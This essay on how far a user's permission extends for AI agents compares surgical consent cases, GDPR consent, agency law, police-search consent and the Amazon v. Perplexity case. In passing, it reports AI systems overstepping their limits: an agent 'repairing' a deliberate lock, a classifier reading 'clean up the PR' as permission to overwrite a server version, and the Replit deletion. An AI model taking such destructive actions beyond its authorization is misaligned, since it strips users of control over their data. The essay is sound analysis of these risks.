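Hospitals could try to avoid these disputes by having patients sign a form authorizing any treatment the surgeon considers advisable. In *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company* (1960), the Louisiana Court of Appeal examined such a form. Dolly Rogers had gone to the hospital to have her appendix removed. Her surgeon also removed her uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes. He admitted that there had been no emergency and that he had removed them as a precaution.

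Rogers had signed a printed form on admission. It authorized any treatment and anesthetics that the doctors thought "this operation" required, and it described the operation as advisable without naming it. The court called the form "so ambiguous as to be almost completely worthless" and awarded Rogers $3,500 and her husband $300.

The court relied heavily on what Rogers wanted. She had been trying to have a child with her second husband and had consulted the same surgeon about it years earlier, so she was very unlikely to have agreed to lose her reproductive organs unless it was absolutely necessary. An agent told to "do whatever you need" could likewise use the user's known aims as a reason to hold back. It would be riskier to use them as a reason to do more, because Rogers's surgeon also believed he was acting in her interest.

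Later courts have been equally reluctant to interpret general wording broadly. *Medical negligence* describes a 2008 case from India's Supreme Court in which a patient had agreed to a laparoscopy, where a surgeon looks into the abdomen through a small cut, and to "laparotomy if needed", which means opening the abdomen. The surgeon removed her uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes. The court held that her consent didn't cover removing these organs and that the surgeon should have waited until she woke up.

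In the Indian case, the surgeon got consent from the patient's mother during the operation, but the court held it invalid because the patient was a competent adult. The Louisiana court had been more accepting of relatives' consent, and criticized Rogers's surgeon for not asking her husband, who was one floor below. In *Murray*, the husband had signed a general form, but the court held that it didn't authorize a sterilization. If an agent can't reach its user, an available spouse or colleague may also lack the authority to give permission.

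However, courts have sometimes accepted general permission. Skinner cites older American cases in which they found consent because the patient had told the doctor to remedy the problem or do whatever was necessary to give relief. Those patients had at least chosen to leave the treatment to the doctor. Someone who signs a printed form on the way into the hospital may not have thought about it at all, and the same is true of many people who click "Always allow".

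### Agreeing in advance on what might happen

The Louisiana court remarked that surgeons could usually avoid liability through an "exceedingly easy and simple procedure" before the operation, presumably asking the patient. In Britain, the GMC now tells doctors to agree on the scope of a patient's consent beforehand and not to exceed it except in an emergency. Agreeing beforehand is particularly important if another procedure may become possible once the patient can't make decisions, or if a complication could leave more than one way to proceed.

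Doctors should also discuss which treatments the patient would refuse and under what circumstances. They have to record the discussion and make the record easy to find. Rogers's surgeon had no such record. When asked in court what he had told her, he gave answers such as "I probably told her".

A recorded refusal limits even a surgeon with broad discretion. Skinner describes one patient who told a surgeon not to remove any bone during a foot operation, and another who told a surgeon not to cut the sphincter muscle. Neither surgeon was free to disregard the instruction. The rule in *Kennedy* would not apply either, because a refusal is clear proof that the consent wasn't general.

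A user can make the same kind of agreement with an agent. Before a cleanup, the user might say, "If the drive fills up, you can delete installers, but never photos." The permission to delete installers is broad but applies only if the drive fills up, while the ban on deleting photos always applies. That one sentence covers a situation in which the agent might otherwise have to guess.

A surgeon who has such an agreement may still need to ask the patient again later. The GMC tells doctors to speak to the patient again immediately before treatment, even if there is already a plan, because the options may have changed or the patient may have changed their mind. Similarly, an agreement with an agent is most useful when the user can't answer.

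### When an agent meets an obstacle

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a photo library to a second drive overnight, and the second drive fills up halfway through. The agent could make room by deleting some old videos on that drive. But the original photos are safe, and waiting for the user to answer in the morning would delay the copy by only a few hours. Deleting the videos would be convenient but not necessary, like the sterilization in *Murray*, so the agent should stop and ask.

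Most of the obstacles in the benchmarks, such as the read-only files and failed logins that Lim and Neo's agents found, put only the completion of the task at risk. The surgeons were at least responding to a threat to the patient's health.

A case closer to *Marshall* might involve an agent updating an online shop at night. It finds that the server's disk will be full in ten minutes, after which the shop will start losing customers' orders. It messages the owner and gets no reply. Under the surgical test, the agent could delete old log files if it could not compress or move them. It should delete only enough to protect the orders until the owner replies, because deleting all the logs would again be merely convenient.

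OpenAI's 2025 rules were stricter than this and allowed no exceptions to the agreed scope. A reasonable case for that strictness is that an agent may be the only judge of its own emergency, whereas a surgeon who claims one may have to defend the claim in court against expert witnesses. GPT-5.6 Terra's "routine repair" of a deliberate lock suggests that an agent may judge badly. The shop owner can avoid relying on the agent's judgment by specifying in advance which logs it may delete if the disk fills up.

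A surgeon can't wake the patient to ask a question, and stopping may mean a second operation. The North Carolina court loosened the rule for these reasons. They usually don't apply to an AI agent, which can usually reach the user and stop without causing harm. The court's argument therefore supports a stricter rule for agents, because a user at the keyboard is like a patient before anesthesia, whom the surgeon has to ask.

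For urgent decisions, *Consent Guidance* (2018), from Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, tells doctors to consider whether the patient is likely to regain the capacity to consent in time. An agent can likewise consider whether a user who is asleep or in a meeting is likely to return in time. Users who are away will normally be back soon, and a file seldom has to be deleted before then.

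Some tasks are harder to interrupt. If an agent stops halfway through converting a database to a new format, the database may be unusable until someone finishes the conversion or restores a backup. The agent should therefore ask about foreseeable problems before it starts, just as a surgeon has to ask before the patient is anesthetized.

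## What does data protection law mean by specific consent?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be specific to a purpose, and one consent can cover everything an organization does with a person's data for that purpose. In medicine, by contrast, a patient consents to a particular operation, so permission to treat the right ear doesn't extend to the left.

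The GDPR has unusually detailed rules on digital permission, and since it took effect in 2018, researchers have measured how people respond when websites ask for consent under it. But it regulates organizations that handle personal data, so it doesn't settle how a user must instruct an agent to clear a drive.

### The conditions for valid consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) explains how the EU's national regulators understand these words.

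People give consent freely if they have a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. Consent to share location data for advertising isn't freely given if a photo app won't work without it. Consent is informed if people know at least who wants which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent. It is unambiguous if they do something deliberate to show agreement, so scrolling down a page doesn't count. Clicking "Always allow" does count, though the person clicking may not be well informed.

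Article 7 also requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters, so a company cannot hide it in its terms and conditions. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Some riskier uses of data require explicit consent. They include processing health data and other sensitive information (Article 9), making significant decisions about someone by automated means (Article 22), and sending data to countries without adequate protection (Article 49). "Explicit" means that people have to express their consent in an express statement. The board suggests that an organization can ask for consent twice, first through an email reply saying "I agree" and then through a link or a code sent by text message.

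Article 49 also comes close to requiring item-specific authorization. The person must agree to "the proposed transfer" after hearing about its risks, and the board's predecessor considered consent inappropriate for periodic or continuous transfers. This makes sense because a transfer is hard to undo, and nobody can be sure of retrieving data once it has left.

### Purposes and operations

For most processing, though, "specific" refers to the purpose. The board writes that consent may cover different operations "as long as these operations serve the same purpose". The purpose has to be reasonably precise, and "improving users' experience" or "future research" is usually too vague.

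The board calls the separation of purposes "granularity". Its example is a retailer that makes a single request to email customers its own marketing and to share their details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because customers can't accept one use and refuse the other. If the retailer asks separately about sharing, one answer can cover several companies, as long as the retailer has named each of them and they all use the data for the same purpose. So customers don't have to approve every email or every transfer.

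An agent's authorization should resemble specific consent in one respect: it can cover several steps that serve the same purpose. If a user asks an agent to find an invoice, the agent can search the mailbox, open messages and read attachments without asking about each step, because they all serve the stated purpose and separate requests would tell the user almost nothing new.

But stating a purpose does little to limit destructive means. "Free up space" is a clear purpose, and deleting all 400 files on the drive would achieve it. The GDPR doesn't treat deletion as a special case, since its definition of processing includes erasure and destruction alongside collection and storage. It limits the means through other rules, such as the requirement to use no more data than the purpose needs. An agent could follow a similar rule and delete no more than necessary, but the agent would then decide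 what was necessary.

The GDPR also relies on people being able to withdraw consent. The board describes consent as a reversible decision, which lets people stop a use of their data that they come to dislike, but withdrawing consent can't undo a deletion. Consent to a purpose therefore seems specific enough for steps the agent can reverse, while an irreversible step also needs permission for the operation and some way to determine its targets.

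Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gave similar advice in ten recommendations for users of AI assistants and agents, published on October 27, 2026. According to Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, the AEPD distinguishes reading from sending, editing or deleting. It advises users to turn on confirmation for sending, sharing, deleting, paying and accepting terms, and to avoid "always allow". These are all operations, although the AEPD enforces a law built around purposes. A single confirmation could still cover a batch of files, so the advice is less demanding than a rule requiring users to name every item.

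### The Planet49 lottery

In 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery with two checkboxes below the entry form. The first was empty, and ticking it allowed sponsors and partners to contact the entrant with offers. The second was already ticked and allowed the company to place cookies, small files that let it track the entrant's browsing for advertising.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that the pre-ticked box didn't produce valid consent. If someone leaves a box ticked, nobody can tell whether they agreed or never noticed it. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't show agreement to the cookies, because a company can't infer consent to one thing from a person's wishes about another. Anthropic's classifier made the same kind of inference when it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the version on the server.

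Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the first box in 2020. Entrants could go through a list of 57 companies and reject the ones they didn't want to hear from, or let Planet49 choose. The judges thought Planet49 had made the list laborious so that people would give up and leave the choice to the company. Entrants who hadn't read the list didn't know whose advertising they had accepted, so their consent wasn't specific.

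This ruling is a problem for any harness that lists 300 file names above a "Delete all" button, because naming the items makes an authorization specific only if the user takes in the names. The designer may not have intended to wear the user down, but a user who can't reasonably read the list knows no more about what they're agreeing to than Planet49's entrants did.

### Consent to an area of research

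The GDPR allows, to some extent, the broad consent that biobanks use. Recital 33, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, states that scientists often can't fully identify the purpose of their research when they collect data. It says people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work follows recognized ethical standards.

The board reads the recital narrowly. It says researchers still have to describe their purpose as well as they can, and should seek consent for later stages as the project becomes clearer. Health data needs closer scrutiny.

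Unlike these researchers, an agent clearing a drive knows the purpose from the start. It doesn't know which files it will find until it lists the folder. The justification for a broad permission therefore weakens during the task, often within seconds, and the agent can ask the user a more specific question before it deletes anything.

### A test for scope creep

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose for using data an organization has already collected is compatible with the original one. The factors are not ranked, and the list is not exhaustive.

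Suppose a user gives an agent access to a mailbox to find an invoice. The agent finds it, notices that the mailbox is nearly full, and considers deleting old messages with large attachments.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Deleting mail after finding the invoice |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Weak, because the invoice doesn't depend on free space |
| Context, including the relationship between the parties | The user handed over access for a search |
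| Nature of the data | Mail can include medical, legal and financial records |
| Possible consequences | The user may lose the only copy of something |
| Safeguards | Moving messages to the trash would allow recovery for a while |

Four factors count against deletion, and the fifth supports it only if the user notices in time. Saving a copy of the invoice to the user's accounts folder would fit the factors much better because it is closely linked to the search and easy to undo.

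Because the factors have no fixed weights, an agent could probably use them to justify proceeding. If the mailbox were so full that it was rejecting new mail, including a corrected invoice, the agent could argue that the link was strong. It might then treat the trash folder as a sufficient safeguard, even if the email provider empties it after a month.

The board is stricter when the organization originally relied on consent. In its example, a cable TV network has subscribers' consent to use their viewing habits to suggest films. If the network later wants to let other companies target advertising based on those habits, it has to ask again. The board allows an exception only where another legal ground fits the new use better. A user's authorization is more like consent than like the other legal grounds, so the stricter rule seems right for agents too. An agent could use the five factors to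 recognize that it is drifting from its task, but passing the test shouldn't count as permission to delete.

### What happened when websites asked

Websites in the EU generally need consent that meets the GDPR's conditions before they place cookies that aren't necessary for the service. The resulting banners are in effect a large-scale test of specific consent.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More visitors accepted tracking when the banner offered a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category of cookie or each company separately. The researchers estimated that only about 0.1% would actively agree to third-party cookies if every box started empty, as the GDPR's principles imply it should. The privacy campaign group noyb says that manipulative banners get consent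 rates of up to 90%, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. The figures come from different settings, but people's views on privacy can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on that page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

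So people agreed less often when the question was more specific. They may have accepted cookies in general but objected to some particular uses, much as the Americans in De Vries's biobank survey became less willing when they read about abortion research. Or they may have found it tedious to tick several boxes, in which case their responses to the detailed banners partly reflected how patient they were.

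Neither study shows how often users would approve an agent's requests. Visitors can often still read a page after ignoring its cookie banner, but users who ignore an agent's question may not get their task done, which pushes them toward saying yes.

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people in France. The design affected what people chose, and the effect carried over to neutral banners they saw shortly afterwards. If agents' requests work the same way, a screen that makes approving easier than refusing could influence how the user answers the next request, even if that request is worded fairly.

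Many websites also seem to keep collecting data after a user refuses. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked about 97,000 websites automatically and found that this was probably true of 65.4% of those that offered a way to refuse. As with the Replit deletion, a refusal protects people only if the software enforces it.

### The EU's plan for fewer banners

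In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One aim was to "limit consent fatigue", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposal would have let users state their choice once, for instance in their browser, and required websites to respect it.

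The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed that idea in its negotiating position, announced on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook*. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would let websites skip consent for some purposes, including security and anonymous statistics about their own visitors. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click and then wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany thought three months was enough and that it voted against the overall position, along with Austria and Estonia.

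None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions will then have to negotiate a final text. Member states would get another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law. In September, 19 groups asked the EU to bring back the browser signal and make it binding for each company and each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

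Agent developers could adopt the waiting period without legislation. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent shouldn't ask again ten minutes later in different words, because a user tired of the question may eventually say yes.

### What regulators say about agents

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that organizations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than their instructions require. It is also concerned about agents with access to databases they don't need. Requiring a precise purpose offers little protection if the developer can write "assist the user" and treat everything as covered.

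Explicit consent is particularly difficult to obtain. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes the regulator's concern that agents may come across or infer sensitive data unrelated to their task. For example, the invoice agent might open a message from a clinic. The user couldn't have made an express statement about that message beforehand, because neither the user nor the agent had predicted that it would come up.

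The people who write to the user haven't consented to anything. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), says they probably don't know that an agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, and announced on December 4, 2026, that these companies had committed not to do it. According to Hennis, the AEPD also tells users that their authorization doesn't cover other people's data.

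### Is consent the wrong tool?

Some legal scholars conclude from experiences like these that consent can't do what the law expects of it. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that people deal with too many organizations to manage each one separately, and that harm often arises later, when someone combines data that seemed innocuous. Schermer, Custers and van der Hof (2014), in *The crisis of consent*, argue that stricter requirements can weaken consent by causing consent fatigue. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, sees agents as a further challenge to the law's assumptions about consent because they pursue open-ended goals and create their own ways of working.

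The privacy group noyb blames the companies that design the requests. It argues that websites use manipulative banners to annoy people until they agree, and that a company could instead "simply leave them in peace". The board also acknowledges "click fatigue" but makes organizations responsible for solving it, and mentions browser settings as one solution.

The experiments partly support noyb. A missing refusal button changed the answers of more than a fifth of the people in Nouwens's study, so the observed consent rates are poor evidence of how people would answer a fair question. But even if every website used a fair banner, people would still see a great many banners, and no single website can solve that problem.

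An agent's developer can do more to limit the number of consent requests, because one harness handles all of them. The harness can drop trivial questions and combine related ones, so the user can focus on permanent deletions. The scholars' objection about volume is therefore weaker for agents than for websites. Their broader point, that some protection shouldn't depend on the user's choice at all, still applies to a colleague's messages in a shared mailbox.

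## How do courts read the limits of an authorization?

The GDPR sets rules for how organizations ask for permission. Courts usually get involved later, when someone has acted on a permission and the parties disagree about what it covered. Many of these disputes fall under the law of agency, which applies when one person acts for another, as when a broker sells a client's house or a daughter manages her father's money. The client and the father are called principals, and the broker and the daughter are their legal agents.

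The principal rarely has to name each item. Legal agents can generally do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, although the law requires express words for some serious acts.

### What a legal agent could reasonably believe

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 2.01, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), gives legal agents actual authority to act if, "at the time of taking action", they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants them to do so.

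Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, uses section 2.02 to explain the two parts of this authority. Express authority covers what the principal directed. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone who agrees to auction a collection of figurines can accept bids even if nobody mentioned them, and someone delivering a package across the country can buy gasoline.

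If legal agents know what the principal means by a word, they have to use that meaning. Otherwise, courts ask how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instruction in context. For example, if an employer always uses "old" to mean anything from before the last tax return, an assistant can't interpret the word as a stranger would.

Because section 2.01 applies at the moment of action, an instruction may not cover everything it literally describes. A human assistant who received the Downloads instruction and noticed the forgotten tax document would have good reason to doubt that the employer wanted it deleted, and so might have no authority to delete it. An assistant who sorted the folder by date and deleted the older files without reading their names would have a better claim to authority. This seems to reward carelessness, though a court could answer that a reasonable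 assistant would have looked at the list first. An AI agent has less excuse for not looking, since it can read 300 file names in seconds.

Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances should lead the legal agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A person with standing permission to empty the Downloads folder every month would therefore have to stop if they found signed contracts there.

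According to the official comments on section 2.02, even if an instruction leaves room for discretion, a legal agent should doubt that it covers crimes or acts that bring the principal no economic benefit, such as gifts. The agent should also doubt that it covers acts with major legal consequences separate from the requested transaction, such as mortgaging the principal's property.

Open Casebook illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Paul asks Adam to buy him some first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign an ordinary purchase agreement. But the seller, Paul's enemy from junior high, adds a clause sending any claims about the old bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that version, because a request to buy books doesn't suggest that Paul wants to give up a trial over something unrelated. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax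 and estate planning attorney lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form.

This caution concerns unexpected consequences more than irreversible ones. A user who asks an agent to buy a nonrefundable ticket has requested that payment, even though they can't get the money back. But if the agent also accepts an annual membership at checkout, it commits the user to a separate obligation, even if they could cancel within a week.

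### Acts that require express words

A power of attorney authorizes a legal agent to manage someone's property or affairs, often because that person is ill or expects to be. More than half of US states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law. Under section 201, some acts require an express grant of authority. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2019) lists these acts, which include making a gift, creating or changing a trust, changing a beneficiary, and delegating the authority to someone else. A power of attorney that says only "My daughter may do anything I could do" doesn't permit the daughter to do any of these things.

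Under the Act, those general words still let the daughter sell her father's house, run his business and borrow money in his name. They also cover property he acquires later, according to the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Authority that requires specific grant*, and her acts bind him as if he had performed them himself.

Even where the Act requires express words, the principal can authorize gifts in general without approving each one. The Act's optional form lists the sensitive powers separately, and the principal initials the ones they want to grant. Above the list is a warning that these powers could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who inherits it. A principal who initials the line for gifts authorizes even gifts they have never considered, but unless the document provides otherwise, the legal agent can't give any one person more than the annual federal gift tax exclusion.

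French law draws a simpler line. Article 1988 of the Civil Code limits a mandate in general terms to acts of administration, such as collecting rent or arranging repairs. The legal agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property or to perform any other act of ownership. A daughter with a general mandate from her father therefore can't sell his house under French law, though she often could under American law.

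Article 1989 also bars a legal agent from going beyond the mandate, and permission to settle a dispute doesn't include permission to send it to arbitration. Both can end a dispute, but a principal who trusts someone to negotiate may not want a private judge to decide the outcome. An AI agent makes a similar mistake if it treats permission to "clean up" as permission to delete.

### Do these rules target irreversible acts or self-dealing?

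Irreversibility does not explain which acts are on section 201's list, since the list includes changing a beneficiary, which can usually be undone, and omits selling a house, which can't. The table compares four acts under the American rules.

| Act | Can the principal undo it? | Does the principal get something in return? | Does it need express words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the principal's house | Rarely | Yes, the price | No |
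| Giving money to a relative | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Changing a life insurance beneficiary | Usually, while alive and competent | No | Yes |
| Delegating the authority to someone else | Usually, for later acts | Perhaps, a better-qualified person | Yes |

The Act's drafters were mainly concerned about abuse. Their commentary, in a Maine Legislature document, explains that banks and others must accept a valid power of attorney but don't have to investigate the legal agent. In exchange, the Act sets stricter requirements for powers that could dissipate the principal's property or alter their estate plan. It is strictest about self-dealing, and legal agents who aren't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant generally can't use a gift-making power to benefit themselves unless the power of attorney allows it.

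The Restatement takes a similar approach to conflicts of interest. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as a legal agent buying the principal's property. But the legal agent has to disclose the important facts. The consent also has to concern either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship, so permission to do anything at all isn't enough.

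The acts on the American list let a dishonest relative take property without giving anything in return, which explains the list better than irreversibility does. Irreversibility still matters in practice, because many principals have dementia by the time someone uses the document. They can no longer change the beneficiary back, and their death makes the new choice final. But they can't undo the sale of their house either, and general words permit that sale.

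The French rule is closer to one about irreversibility. A 2008 decree on adults under legal protection describes acts of disposal as those that significantly change the person's property, substantially reduce its capital value, or lastingly alter the person's rights. The match is imperfect, since French lawyers usually treat selling a perishable harvest as an act of administration even though the sale is final. The crop would otherwise spoil, and selling it is part of running a farm.

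The law on powers of attorney therefore gives only limited support for a special rule about irreversible actions by AI agents. An AI agent has no relatives who could benefit from its actions, although its developer might profit from steering users toward certain shops. The more common danger is an honest mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a photo. Express permission to delete photos does little to prevent such a mistake unless something also identifies which photos to delete.

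### Consent to a police search

Courts face a question closer to the AI agent's when someone consents to a police search. In the United States, that consent lets the police search without a warrant, but only within its limits.

In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), an officer who suspected a driver of carrying drugs asked permission to search his car, and the driver agreed. The officer found a folded paper bag on the floor, opened it, and found cocaine. The Florida courts held that consent to search the car didn't extend to the closed bag. The US Supreme Court reversed, ruling that the scope of consent depends on what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the conversation. The driver's consent covered the bag because he knew the officer was looking for drugs, he had set no limits, and people often keep drugs in containers.

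The majority also said that a person who agrees to a search of a car's trunk has probably not agreed to let the police break open a locked briefcase inside it. Breaking a lock does lasting damage, unlike opening a paper bag, and the lock suggests that the owner wanted to keep people out.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Stevens, dissented. He thought people expect more privacy in a closed container than in the car around it, and that an officer who wanted to open the bag could have asked. The majority replied that the police don't have to request separate permission for each container, since the driver could have limited the search himself. This reply works less well for users of AI agents because, unlike the driver, who was there and knew what was in his car, they may not know what the agent will find or when to object.

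In *United States v. Osage* (2000), a train passenger let an officer search his luggage. The officer opened one of several cans labeled as tamales, destroying it, and found methamphetamine. The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held that an officer needs explicit authorization or another lawful basis before destroying a container or making it completely useless. General consent to search the luggage wasn't enough, even though it otherwise allowed the officer to examine the can.

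*Osage* is the closest legal precedent for requiring someone to ask specifically before taking an irreversible action. The officer had permission to look for drugs, and opening the can was an effective way to do that, but the court still required the passenger's separate permission to destroy the can. On the same reasoning, an agent told to "find out what's taking up space" could inspect a disk image but not erase it.

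Other courts have read the limits of consent differently. In *United States v. Strickland* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit held that consent to search a car didn't permit an officer to slash the spare tire. It still upheld the search because the officer had found enough evidence to justify it without consent. The Third Circuit was more permissive in *United States v. Kim* (1994), holding that general consent to search luggage covered sealed canisters inside. In *United States v. Mendoza-Gonzalez* (2003), the Fifth Circuit held that a driver's consent to a search of his trailer allowed officers to open a taped cardboard box inside.

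The Tenth Circuit later limited *Osage* in *United States v. Jackson* (2004), holding that an officer with consent to search a bag could open a container of baby powder because opening it didn't destroy it or make it useless. The rule therefore covers damage that can't be undone, such as opening a tamale can, but not every trace an officer leaves, such as removed tape, which is easy to replace.

Searches are an imperfect comparison because the officer is looking for evidence against the person who consents. This is a reason to read the consent narrowly, and it doesn't apply to an agent working for its user. But the rule in *Osage* also protects people with nothing to hide, since a passenger carrying real tamales would have lost them too.

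### Approval after the fact

When a legal agent exceeds their authority, the principal can ratify the act by approving it afterwards. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. Keeping the benefit can count as approval. If Paul told Adam to spend no more than $500 on books and Adam spent $600, Paul might ratify the purchase by keeping the books once he knows the price.

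Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts. Someone who replies "great, thanks" to the message "cleanup finished" hasn't knowingly approved the loss of a backup the message didn't mention. This is a good reason for an agent to report exactly what it deleted.

Courts also limit whose acts a person can ratify. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in a dispute over unwanted advertising texts that five companies couldn't ratify a message from someone who wasn't their legal agent and didn't claim to be.

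Ratification, or approval after the fact, is of little use after an irreversible action because it can settle who is responsible but can't restore a deleted file. It may also cause problems later, because courts can treat a principal's repeated acceptance of similar acts as a sign that the principal wanted them to continue. But a user who says nothing after an agent exceeds a limit three times may simply have thought it wasn't worth complaining.

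### Private limits and public appearances

A principal can also owe money for an act they never authorized or approved. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a legal agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose Paul tells a bookseller that Adam buys books for him, then privately tells Adam to stay under $500. If Adam signs a contract for $600 of books, Paul probably has to pay the bookseller. Paul may have a claim against Adam, who had a duty to act only within his actual authority.

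The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* states that apparent authority cannot arise solely from what the supposed legal agent does. If Adam walked into the shop and announced that he worked for Paul, that alone wouldn't bind Paul. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Paul dismisses Adam but doesn't tell the bookseller, the shop may reasonably continue to rely on the arrangement.

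The risk is similar when a user gives an AI agent access to a shopping account with a saved card. The shop receives an order from the user's account and can't see that the user told the agent to spend no more than 50 euros. By granting access, the user has given the shop a reason to think the order is genuine. If the agent overspends, the limit may not be a defense against the shop.

Consumer payment protections may not help the user either. US law typically limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized payments to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to *The Next AI Frontier* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But federal credit card law doesn't treat a charge as unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited from it. A user who lent an agent a card and received the wrong suitcase could struggle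 to show that the charge was unauthorized. The merchant may also have to prove what the user allowed, and signed payment mandates are one proposed way to do so.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

All these rules assume that the legal agent is a person. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, even if it serves as an intermediary. A program can't owe its user loyalty or pay damages. A user who wants compensation for a deleted database has to seek it from the developer, whose terms of service may limit its liability.

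A company that supplies AI can be a legal agent, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025, she let age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. The decisions concern discrimination law, so they don't establish that the developer of a personal assistant is the user's legal agent.

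The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or read the terms. The Act treats the program as its user's tool and generally attributes its actions to that user. A federal law from 2000 also recognizes these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

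Scope matters much less under these laws than under agency law. They were written for programs that followed fixed rules, such as a system that reordered stock when supplies ran low, and the owner could have read those rules in advance. An AI agent may choose a product, seller and price that its user never considered. Attributing every choice to the user makes the wording of the authorization almost irrelevant to the seller.

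The 1999 Act lets people cancel some transactions they made by mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as an order for 11 items instead of 1 on a page with no way to correct it. It doesn't clearly cover an error by the user's own agent. A 2024 United Nations model law comes closer. It says the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. So a shop couldn't hold a user to an order for 4,000 light bulbs if the mistake was obvious. The model law has no force unless a country adopts it, and it wouldn't help with a plausible mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong weekend.

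Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that no court had applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit still found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit was deciding whether a user's permission is enough to let an AI agent into someone else's website. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop from the user's Amazon account. On October 31, 2025, a lawyer for Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

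Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, on March 9, 2026. She thought Amazon was likely to show that the access was unauthorized, whether or not the users had permitted it, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that had users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts but kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold about a week later.

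On August 4, the Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction. The judges concluded that users were accessing Amazon's computers from their own, with the assistant's help. They wrote that however advanced the assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's servers, it couldn't have accessed them without authorization. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

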